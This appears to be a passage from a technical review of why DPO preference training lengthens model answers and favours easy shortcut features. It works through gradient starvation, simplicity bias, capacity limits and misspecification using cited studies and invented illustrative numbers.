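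The first step on this score therefore depends on the mean gap in length, which is 3.9 tokens in HH, not on the length-only accuracy. The earlier invented dataset, in which the longer answer won 70 percent of the time but the mean gap was one token, would barely move the score at first. A model could still learn the rule "the longer answer wins", but it would need more than a constant change in the probability of ending.

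### Why the outputs outgrow the data

The DPO models of Park and colleagues wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still when $\beta$ was smaller, which is surprising because the gaps in the data are so small. The researchers trained all the parameters of Pythia 2.8B, an openly released model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH and on the Reddit summaries. They used $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers to evaluation prompts from the resulting models. Many of these answers had lengths far outside the range typical of the training pairs.

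Lengthening is common in other models too, but their answers don't usually double in length. Liu, Bai and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback with six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, all with $\beta = 0.1$. On a standard set of 805 instructions, answers grew by 8 to 41 percent. On a second set of 80 questions, one model gave shorter answers after DPO. In *BA-DPO* (2026), which used a dataset with human labels, answers grew by 96 tokens for a model of 0.5 billion parameters and 68 for one of 8 billion.

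The end-of-answer illustration suggests how a small bias in the data could have so large an effect. Suppose again that a model can change only its ending probability, starting from a mean length of 100 tokens. The answers in each pair differ by 100 tokens and the longer one wins 52 percent of the time, so the mean gap is 4 tokens, as in HH. The loss is lowest when the model's implied probability that the longer answer wins is also 52 percent, which requires a margin of 0.08. The ending probability that produces this margin depends on $\beta$:

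| $\beta$ | Ending probability at the lowest loss | Mean length of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0084 | about 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | about 490 |
| 0.05 | none (the loss keeps falling as this probability approaches zero) | no limit |

With $\beta = 0.05$, even a model that never stopped would reach a margin of only 0.05. The calculation overstates what happens in practice, because real models can widen the margin in other ways and train for a limited number of steps. But Park and colleagues found the same pattern, in which answers are much longer than the bias would suggest and longer still at a smaller $\beta$. Fitting the data requires only a small difference in reward between a short and a long answer, but producing that difference by changing the probability of ending the answer requires a large change in how long the model writes.

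Park and colleagues explain the lengthening by extrapolation, meaning that the model applies what it learned from the training pairs to answers unlike any of them. They calculated the implicit reward with $\beta = 0.1$. Reward and length had little or no correlation on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward on answers the trained model had written itself. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports a similar effect from labelling new pairs with the implicit reward. The winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones.

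Some of this correlation would arise even if the model had learned no preference for length. When a model writes an answer, it tends to produce tokens that it now gives more probability than the reference model does. Averaged over the possible next tokens, each term in the reward sum is then a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards whenever the two models differ. For example, if training had taught a model only to use British spelling, its answers would be no longer than before, but the longer ones would still tend to have higher implicit rewards.

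Park and colleagues' results give some reason to take this seriously, because the correlation also appeared in models they had trained with a length penalty, whose answers stayed much closer to their original length. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for length than the doubling in answer length is.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

Extrapolation has so much influence because the loss does little to constrain answers outside the data. In the first section's example, a rise of 4 for the chosen answer and a fall of 6 for the rejected one gave the same margin as a fall of 2 for the chosen answer and 12 for the rejected one. In the second case, both answers become less likely. Since probabilities must sum to one, other answers become more likely, and the loss is the same whichever answers those are.

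In their 2024 work on overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues treated each possible answer to each prompt as a separate coordinate and each preference pair as a row with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. A dataset has far fewer rows than there are possible answers, so many changes to the model's log-probabilities leave the margin in every pair, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

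Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. The data contain two comparisons that contradict each other: $y_1$ beat $y_2$ once, and $y_2$ beat $y_1$ once. Nobody compared $y_3$ with anything. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does so too:

| Probability of $y_1$ | Probability of $y_2$ | Probability of $y_3$ | Loss per comparison |
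|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.693 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.693 |

In the limit, the model can give all its probability to the one answer no rater saw. Rafailov and colleagues proved that infinitely many such solutions exist when every prompt has at least one answer outside the data and the preferences leave a suitable direction unconstrained, which can happen when labels contradict each other.

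The problem can occur even without contradictory labels. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that a model can minimise the DPO loss while giving almost no probability to any of the chosen answers. For a simplified model that only counts words, the paper proves that training moves probability towards texts containing only the tokens that most distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one.

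Rafailov and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a recurrent network, an older kind of sequence model, that chose among three options at each step. They first trained it to imitate the chosen sequence, then applied DPO or one of two related losses to a single preference pair. With all three losses, the sequences in the pair became less likely, and the network gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data.

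The data don't determine whether the extra probability goes to long or short answers, since $y_3$ in the three-answer example could just as well be shorter than the others. The direction must come from something else, and a likely source is that a real model shares parameters across answers. If it lowers its probability of ending to fit pairs of 50- to 100-token answers, the same change can affect whether it ends at token 200, where the data offered few examples.

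### When shorter answers win

A model can also learn brevity from the same loss. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to shorten the output of models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. They sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics question in a set and kept the questions for which all 16 were correct. They then used the shortest solution as the chosen answer and the longest as the rejected one.

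They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs. With ordinary DPO, its average output on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell 38 percent, from 4,223 tokens to 2,601, and its accuracy fell from 92.2 to 90.4 percent. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, output fell from 558 tokens to 464 and accuracy hardly changed. The rejected answer was the longer one in every training pair. Liu, Bai and colleagues argued that DPO need not make a model prefer the short answer in this case, but it did so here.

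The labels thus determine the direction of the effect, but its size may differ between the two directions. In the end-of-answer illustration with $\beta = 0.1$, a 52 percent win rate for the longer answer raised the mean length from 100 tokens to about 490. The same win rate for the shorter answer would lower it only to about 56. The probability of continuing changes by about 0.8 percent in both cases, but the mean length is one divided by the probability of ending, which falls from 0.01 to 0.002 in the first case and rises to 0.018 in the second.

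## Why the easiest feature is learned first

Any difference between two answers that widens the margin lowers the loss, so something else must determine which difference a model learns first. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by how a trained model behaves, and their definition doesn't explain how training produces that behaviour. Most of the evidence on how training does so comes from classifiers for images or artificial data, because researchers can plant two features in such data and check which one the network uses.

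### Networks that ignore a better feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained four standard image networks to distinguish two classes of stacked pictures. In one class, a handwritten zero sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten one sat above a photograph of a truck. The digit alone identified the class, while a network given only the photographs got 95.4 percent right. The four networks trained on the stacked pictures reached 100 percent. Shuffling the photographs among the pictures hardly changed their scores, but shuffling the digits left them unable to tell the classes apart, which showed that they were relying on the digits alone.

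Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions like this one. For artificial data, Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one test, the simple feature needed one piece and was right 95 percent of the time, while each of several complex features needed six and was right every time. Small networks with one or two hidden layers relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on new data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. The same networks scored 100 percent when the data didn't contain the simple feature. They had enough capacity to learn the better features, so limited capacity can't be the only reason networks take shortcuts.

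Counting pieces works for artificial data, but nobody has such a count for the length or helpfulness of an answer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They give a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

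### How one feature starves another

One explanation for why networks ignore some features is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea. When a network learns one feature quickly, it soon classifies most examples correctly from that feature alone. Those examples then contribute too little gradient for the network to learn other features. The paper illustrates this with a chess book that marks the best move in every game with a red arrow. A network can fit the whole book by following the arrows, after which training no longer pushes it to learn chess.

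Their theorem concerns two features that occur together in the training examples, with strengths $s_1 > s_2$. If $z_2^*$ is the network's response to the weaker feature at the end of training, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}s_1^2} < 0,$$

so making the stronger feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose output is roughly linear in its parameters, and a small overlap between the features. It uses the cross-entropy loss for two classes, which has the same form as the DPO loss with the margin in place of the classifier's score.

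Pezeshki and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. They coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7 percent accuracy on the test, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming too confident in any one feature, raised accuracy to 68.4 percent. The penalised network had learned the shapes, but it had still learned the colours too, and on blank coloured images it did as badly as the ordinary one (9.4 percent).

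However, this experiment can't show whether the network relied on colour because it was easier to learn or because it predicted the labels better. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 percent of them, while colour predicted more in training.

### Availability against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues designed their artificial data to vary separately how well a feature predicted the label and how available it was. Each example had two hidden features, which they wrote into 100 input numbers along two random directions. The core feature matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the potential shortcut matched it at most that often. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its signal by a constant.

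Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did. The networks preferred the amplified feature when the two were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Networks trained on photographs of birds also relied too much on the background. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell by far more than an ideal classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced the problem.

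Two of their other results make it harder to say what to expect from language models. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times and was right 85 percent of the time, deeper networks were more biased towards it than shallow ones, which doesn't fit a simple rule that bigger networks rely less on shortcuts. Networks without any nonlinear step also had little or no bias. Hermann and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has no bias if it is linear but becomes biased with a common nonlinear unit, though the second proof relies on approximations.

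In real data, availability and predictivity may be hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability in trained networks rose with its correlation with the true label. A feature may therefore look easy to learn partly because it predicts well.

### Only differences produce gradient

Preference training changes the problem in one respect, because the loss contains only a difference between two answers. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \phi_k(x,y)$, and let $\Delta_k = \phi_k(x,y_w) - \phi_k(x,y_l)$ be the amount by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one on feature $k$. Then for each pair

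$$m = \sum_k w_k \Delta_k, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sigma(-m)\,\Delta_k.$$

The second expression is the push that one pair gives to a feature's weight. It is zero whenever the two answers are equal on that feature. In the boiled egg example, both answers gave the right times, so the model can't learn anything about correctness from this pair, however much the rater cared about it. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, always cancels, so it can matter only in combination with something in the answer.

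Two answers rarely have exactly the same length, so length produces some gradient in almost every pair. Pairs in which one answer contains a false statement may be much rarer. Length therefore has the kind of advantage that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* describes, and it is also easy to act on. In DPO, the gradient of an answer's log-probability (times $\beta$) replaces $\phi$, so the same cancellation applies at each step. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) similarly describes shortcuts in reward models as margins widened through features such as verbosity, tone or agreement with the user.

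### Two features, worked through

The following illustration uses invented numbers. The chosen answer is the longer one in 68 percent of pairs and the better one in 85 percent, and the two are independent. Quality is ten times as costly to act on, which means that its weight has to grow ten times as much as length's to widen the margin by the same amount. Write $\ell = 1$ if the chosen answer is longer and $-1$ if it is shorter, and $q = 1$ if it is better and $-1$ if it is worse. The margin is

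$$m = w_L\,\ell + 0.1\,w_Q\,q.$$

Both weights start at zero, so every margin is zero and every pair has the weight $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Averaging the push over all pairs gives the initial speeds:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}w_L}{\mathrm{d}t} = 0.5\,(0.68 - 0.32) = 0.18, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{d}w_Q}{\mathrm{d}t} = 0.5 \times 0.1\,(0.85 - 0.15) = 0.035.$$

The length weight grows about five times as fast as the quality weight, although quality is the better predictor. If both features had been equally easy to act on, the quality weight would have grown about twice as fast as the length weight. The gap is even wider in the margin because each unit of quality weight adds only 0.1 to it. Length's contribution to the margin initially grows at 0.18 and quality's at 0.0035, a ratio of about 51 to 1.

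Following the two equations forward in time gives these contributions to the margin:

| Time | Length, $w_L$ | Quality, $0.1\,w_Q$ | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 68% |
| about 285 | 0.66 | 0.66 | changes from 68% to 85% |
| End of training | 0.75 | 1.73 | 85% |

While length contributes more than quality, it decides every pair on which they disagree, so the model orders all pairs by length. A model trained only until time 100 would have learned something about quality but would still favour length whenever the two disagreed. With longer training, quality would contribute more than length, and the weights would end up at those of an ideal classifier. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models have little bias. The example can explain why length is learned first, but a lasting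 preference for length would need another cause, such as a nonlinear network or a limit on capacity that stops the weights from reaching their final values.

The example also shows how much starvation to expect. Suppose length alone has settled at a weight of 0.75 and quality has yet to contribute:

| Pairs | Share | Margin | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen | 68% | 0.75 | 0.32 |
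| Shorter answer chosen | 32% | −0.75 | 0.68 |

Every pair started with a weight of 0.5. The pairs that length already orders correctly have since lost about a third of their weight, and the others have gained some. The average pair weight has fallen to 0.435, which reduces the gradient on the quality weight by only 13 percent, from 0.035 to 0.030. If the longer answer had won in 95 percent of pairs, the length weight would have settled at 2.94, the average pair weight would have dropped to 0.095, and the gradient on the quality weight would have fallen by 81 percent.

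In general, a feature that orders a share $p$ of pairs correctly leaves a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of the original push on an independent feature. In the datasets where researchers counted how often the longer answer won, it won roughly 56 to 67 percent of the time, so length would remove between 1 and 12 percent of the push on everything else. Starvation by length alone therefore looks weak in this simple model, and most of quality's delay comes from its lower availability. Easy features such as length, formatting and a friendly tone could have a larger effect together, since they might jointly order far more pairs correctly than length alone does.

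The factor of ten is an assumption, and nobody has measured the corresponding number for a language model. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes, in its theory of reasoning, that shortcuts are much easier to learn than reasoning. The end-of-answer illustration makes this plausible for length but doesn't show how much easier length is to learn.

### Which behaviours DPO learns first

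Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, tested the order of learning in DPO itself. For each personality trait, belief or goal, they used 500 statements that expressed it and 500 that went against it. The model had to answer whether it would say each statement. The chosen answer was "Yes" for the first group and "No" for the second.

Their explanation rests on what they call preference distinguishability. Before training, the model turns each statement into a list of $d$ numbers, its last hidden state. The distinguishability of a behaviour is the distance between the average hidden state of the matching statements and that of the opposing ones, which they write as $d^{\Delta}$. If DPO trains only the last layer $W_U$, which turns hidden states into scores for tokens, then under some conditions on the data they prove that, with high probability,

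$$\|W_U(t) - W_U(0)\| \le 6\,\beta'\eta\, t\, d^{\,\Delta - 1/2}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta'$ is $\beta$ multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. The left side is how far the weights have moved. This is an upper bound, so it limits how fast the model can learn a behaviour with low distinguishability but doesn't guarantee that it learns a more distinguishable one quickly. A second theorem partly provides that guarantee. If the hidden states are tightly clustered, then for a limited number of steps the model's decision boundary turns towards a near-optimal one at a rate at least proportional to the distinguishability.

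Im and Li also derived the first DPO update on a mixture of behaviours. It is proportional to the average, across behaviours, of the difference between the two mean hidden states, so behaviours with large differences dominate it. The same rule holds in the two-feature example, where the mean differences of 0.36 for length and 0.07 for quality give the 5 to 1 ratio of initial speeds.

The experiments matched the theory. On Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable of five behaviours (subscribing to Buddhism) and slowest for the least distinguishable (subscribing to average utilitarianism). This held whether DPO trained the last layer or all the parameters, and Mistral-7B, a model of the same size, behaved similarly. Im and Li then trained two behaviours at once. The loss fell much faster for the behaviour with the higher priority under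 the theory when the gap in priority was large, but at about the same pace for both when the priorities were close.

Training also moved the hidden states of matching and opposing statements further apart. When Im and Li reversed the labels, models that had already undergone DPO learned the opposite preference faster than models that hadn't. DPO therefore seems to make the distinctions it teaches easier for later training to use.

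These experiments don't test length directly, because every answer was a single "Yes" or "No". Distinguishability also combines how available a feature is with how predictive it is, two properties that Hermann and colleagues separated. When two groups of hidden states lie close together, they may overlap, which makes the distinction between them both less available and less predictive. The experiments do show that DPO, in models of this size, learns some preferences well before others from the same amount of data, and that the model's existing representations help determine which ones it learns first.

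### Planted shortcuts under three training methods

If models learn easy features first, DPO might be more vulnerable to shortcuts than training that doesn't compare answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two alternatives on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains it on answers individually labelled good or bad.

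They planted nine misleading patterns in the training data, none of them length. In arithmetic word problems, for example, the correct solutions always contained certain words, or the answers always lay between 1 and 5. In questions about a document, the chosen answers contained a date, or always declined to give an answer. Each pattern affected either 10 or 90 percent of the training data, and the researchers then tested accuracy on a broader range of questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the three model sizes, in percent, with 10 percent contamination and then with 90:

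| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
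| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the two remaining patterns, both in the instruction task, most models scored close to zero at either level.

DPO's scores fell by at most 3.0 points as contamination rose, compared with 10.7 for KTO and 35.7 for SFT. However, DPO scored lower than SFT in seven of the eight comparisons on documents. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that preference methods may overemphasise token patterns on documents. But DPO's scores were about as low with 10 percent contamination as with 90, so the planted patterns are unlikely to be the main reason.

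The comparison is also uneven, because SFT went through the data three times and DPO only once, with a learning rate almost seven times as high for SFT. DPO's document scores stayed near 30 percent for almost every pattern and both levels, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models. Shuieh and colleagues don't report scores from before training, which would show whether that was the case. Without matched amounts of training, the results show that DPO doesn't always learn shortcuts, but they can't establish that it resists them better than SFT.

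The smallest model also did not lose the most accuracy under DPO. With the "no answer" pattern, which hurt DPO most among the document tasks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 6.3 points for the 8-billion one, but rose by 0.2 points for the 3-billion one. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust overall, but call the evidence inconclusive.

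## Why limited capacity should favour a single feature

In the two-feature example, the weight on quality eventually exceeded the weight on length. A limit on capacity could prevent this by keeping the weights from reaching their final values, and adding a budget to the example shows when it would.

### A budget for the two-feature model

Suppose the two weights have to share a budget $B$:

$$w_L^2 + w_Q^2 \le B^2.$$

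As before, a quality weight of 10 adds as much to the margin as a length weight of 1. If training continues until the loss is as low as the budget allows, the weights come out as follows:

| Budget $B$ | Length weight (and contribution) | Quality weight | Quality's contribution | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 68% |
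| 3 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 68% |
| 6.5 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.65 | changes from 68% to 85% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 85% |
| No limit | 0.75 | 17.3 | 1.73 | 85% |

Under the smallest budget, the length weight is about five times the quality weight. This equals the ratio of their initial speeds in training, because the best use of a tiny budget is to follow the first gradient. At a budget of 1, the quality weight is larger than the length weight, but it adds too little to the margin to change the order of any pair. Quality determines the order only above a budget of 6.5, which is more than a third of what the ideal weights need.

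Now suppose quality takes up as much capacity as length. The initial push on quality is then 0.35, against 0.18 for length, so quality contributes more when capacity is small. It also contributes more when capacity is larger. Whenever the two contributions are equal, the push on quality exceeds the push on length by 0.17, so the loss is never lowest where they are equal. The model orders 85 percent of pairs correctly at every capacity.

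A capacity limit therefore favours length only if length takes up less capacity than quality, but the difference doesn't have to be large. With these predictivities, length is the better choice when capacity is small once quality takes up about 1.4 times as much of it.

How much a model learns about quality also depends on the form of the budget. If the budget caps the sum of the two weights instead of the sum of their squares, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on length, for any budget up to 0.61. The model then learns nothing about quality, whereas under the cap on squares it learns a little. Nobody knows which form best describes a language model.

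### What each kind of limit restricts

If a small model learns fewer axes, lack of room to represent them is unlikely to be the reason. Raters compare answers on a handful of broad axes, and even small language models represent each token with hundreds of numbers. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) finds that room does limit a toy network, where features compete for a small number of dimensions. Many of them get either a full dimension or none, depending on how much they matter to the loss.

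More plausibly, a small model can't compute some features. A model can favour the longer answer just by lowering its probability of stopping, but to favour the answer with the right boiling times, it must have learned how long eggs take to boil. Shrinking the model could therefore make it harder to favour correct answers but no harder to favour long ones.

When developers train only a small set of added weights, they usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

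$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank of the adapter. A rank-1 adapter can change a layer's output along only one direction, which suggests that rank counts the axes a model can learn. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) makes a related connection. Under a linear approximation, it proves that adjusting $k$ features inside a model amounts to a weight update of rank at most $k$.

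However, a reward is a single number, and a weighted sum of length, warmth and correctness can lie along one direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO's effect, in a local approximation, as a shift of the hidden state along one roughly fixed direction. The derivation covers only a single next token, and different pairs of tokens may call for different directions. If the approximation is good, a low rank may stop the model from weighing these qualities differently for different prompts, without necessarily reducing how many it uses.

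The evidence on rank is mixed. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) warns that an adapter whose rank is too small may not capture enough of the training data. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), the training loss of a 9-billion-parameter model fell from 1.13 at rank 4 to 0.99 at rank 32. But that model was learning to imitate whole answers, which takes more information than learning which of two answers was preferred. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at minimal ranks, and an argument that reinforcement learning updates need little capacity.

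Each preference label carries at most one bit, so the roughly 64,000 labels in UltraFeedback contain at most 64,000 bits. The rank-4 adapter in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* has 4.5 million parameters, which is more than enough to store them, though it may be too few to compute the response qualities they reflect.

One direct comparison suggests that training an adapter makes a model no more prone to learning a bias than training all its parameters. *BA-DPO* trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on data containing a bias. The model's score on one measure of that bias rose from 0.50 to 0.96 with all parameters trainable and to 0.95 with a rank-32 adapter. With a higher learning rate, the adapter reached nearly 1.00. These are single runs, and rank 32 is not very restrictive.

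The number of trainable parameters also does not fully measure this kind of capacity. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), adapters in the middle layers of two models reached a lower DPO loss on held-out pairs than adapters of the same total size spread over all layers.

### Why a KL budget is different

A KL budget limits how much a model's outputs can change, regardless of how hard the changes are to compute. Suppose that half of a reference model's answers are long and half are good, independently of each other. Raising the share of long answers to 73 percent moves the model by a KL divergence of 0.11, and so does raising the share of good answers to 73 percent. When both changes use the same amount of the budget, as they do here, optimisation favours quality over length at every budget.

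Since $\beta$ doesn't cap the movement in DPO, the two-feature model would reach the same contributions to the margin at any $\beta$ if it trained to the lowest loss. But a larger $\beta$ speeds up learning in this example, because the gradient and the effect of each change on the margin are both proportional to $\beta$. Under plain gradient descent, doubling $\beta$ therefore makes both contributions grow four times as fast. In a run of fixed length, the model with the larger $\beta$, and so the smaller KL budget, would get further past the stage at which length decides. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesised the opposite, based on measurements of three model sizes. Practical optimisers rescale gradients, which weakens the effect but doesn't obviously reverse it.

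Their hypothesis could still hold if a model can't target quality precisely. A model that only roughly recognises good answers has to change the probabilities of many other answers to favour the good ones, so improving quality requires a large KL divergence from the reference model. The tight KL budget would then matter because the model can't compute quality precisely. But a small model does not automatically stay close to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues' smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached much higher KL values than the larger ones under the same settings.

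### When a model cannot express the true reward

The original argument for DPO assumes that the model can assign any probability to any answer. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so they can express only some reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO finds when the true reward function is not one of them.

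Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward $r^*$. Gopalan and colleagues proved that the DPO solution is the expressible reward $r$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big).$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is how often the data compare answers $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between the true and the implied probability that $y$ wins. Geometrically, this projects the true reward onto the nearest point in the set of expressible rewards, and the comparison counts affect which point is nearest. If the true reward is expressible, the distance can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits the common comparisons more closely, which makes its fit to the rare ones worse.

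Their smallest example has one prompt, three answers and a model with a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}+1}\,\big(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\big).$$

The true rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, so answer 2 is the best. At $\theta = 0$, where training starts, all three answers are equally likely. Changing $\theta$ can raise answer 1 and lower answer 2, or the reverse, but can't raise both relative to answer 3. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data, the example works out like this (the implicit rewards leave out a shared constant):

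| Comparisons in the data | Implicit rewards of answers 1, 2, 3 | Probabilities after training | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| Almost only answers 1 and 3 | 1, −1, 0 | 67%, 9%, 24% | 0.85 |

In the last row, answer 1 should rank above answer 3, and the model can only achieve this by raising $\theta$, which pushes answer 2 down. The trained model therefore prefers answer 1 to the best answer and earns a lower average reward than it did before training. This reversal occurs when the data compare answers 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Even the balanced data don't produce the right order, because the model then ranks answer 3 above answer 1.

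To apply the example to length, suppose answer 1 is long and fairly good, answer 2 is short and excellent, and answer 3 is of medium length and poor. The model's only adjustable parameter, $\theta$, is then its preference for length. If most comparisons are between the long answer and the poor one, the model learns to prefer longer answers, even over the short, excellent one.

More labels of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Gopalan and colleagues point out that two-stage RLHF, given an accurate reward model, would have raised the average reward with the same one-parameter policy. The separate reward model can represent the true order even if the language model can't.

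They also proposed a modified loss, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to each answer's reward. The corrections may only take forms that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and reported the percentage change in accuracy on two other test sets:

| Model | RewardBench 2: DPO | RewardBench 2: AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro: DPO | MMLU-Pro: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
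| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +14.3 | +32.4 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +14.1 | +43.3 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | −8.2 | +18.4 | +11.3 | +22.2 |

The two smaller models gained more from the correction on RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected answers, and the smallest gained the most on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. These results are consistent with misspecification being worse in small models. But the models come from different families, and the smallest also improved the most on MMLU-Pro under ordinary DPO.

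Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable parameters separately, by unfreezing between a quarter and all of each model's layers. Accuracy tended to rise as more layers were trained, but gained little beyond 75 percent. AuxDPO's advantage was significant when only the last layer, or a rank-4 adapter in it, was trained. These results support a link between having few trainable parameters and errors in DPO, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the errors favoured long answers.

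### Loss functions and the largest possible margin

Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, for DPO without further constraints, a low loss doesn't guarantee that a model orders pairs correctly. The proof uses a pair of answers so similar that no model in the class can give them a margin above some tiny number, say 0.01. The best model orders this pair correctly and has a loss of 0.688. An untrained model doesn't order it correctly, but its loss is only slightly higher, at 0.693. The theorem assumes that such pairs exist, which is reasonable for near-synonyms, and it describes the worst case over all possible datasets.

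Their remedy is to demand a margin of at least $\gamma$, by replacing the loss $\Phi(m)$ with $\Phi(m-\gamma)$. Capacity enters here, but in a special sense. Mohri and Zhong write $K$ for the largest score difference the model can produce, which isn't its size, its number of trainable parameters or its KL budget. If the model can scale its scores without limit and can order every pair correctly, the cost of demanding a margin vanishes. If $K$ is smaller than $\gamma$, some loss always remains. They measure it by the ratio

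$$\rho = \frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

For a model that reaches the margin $K$ in the right direction on every pair, $\rho$ is the theory's upper bound on the share of misordered pairs. With $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, the bound is 0.70 for the logistic loss that DPO uses, 0.56 for the squared hinge loss and 0.42 for the cubic hinge loss. The hinge losses, which penalise large shortfalls more heavily, therefore have a better guarantee, but not necessarily fewer errors, because the model in this calculation orders every pair correctly under all three losses.

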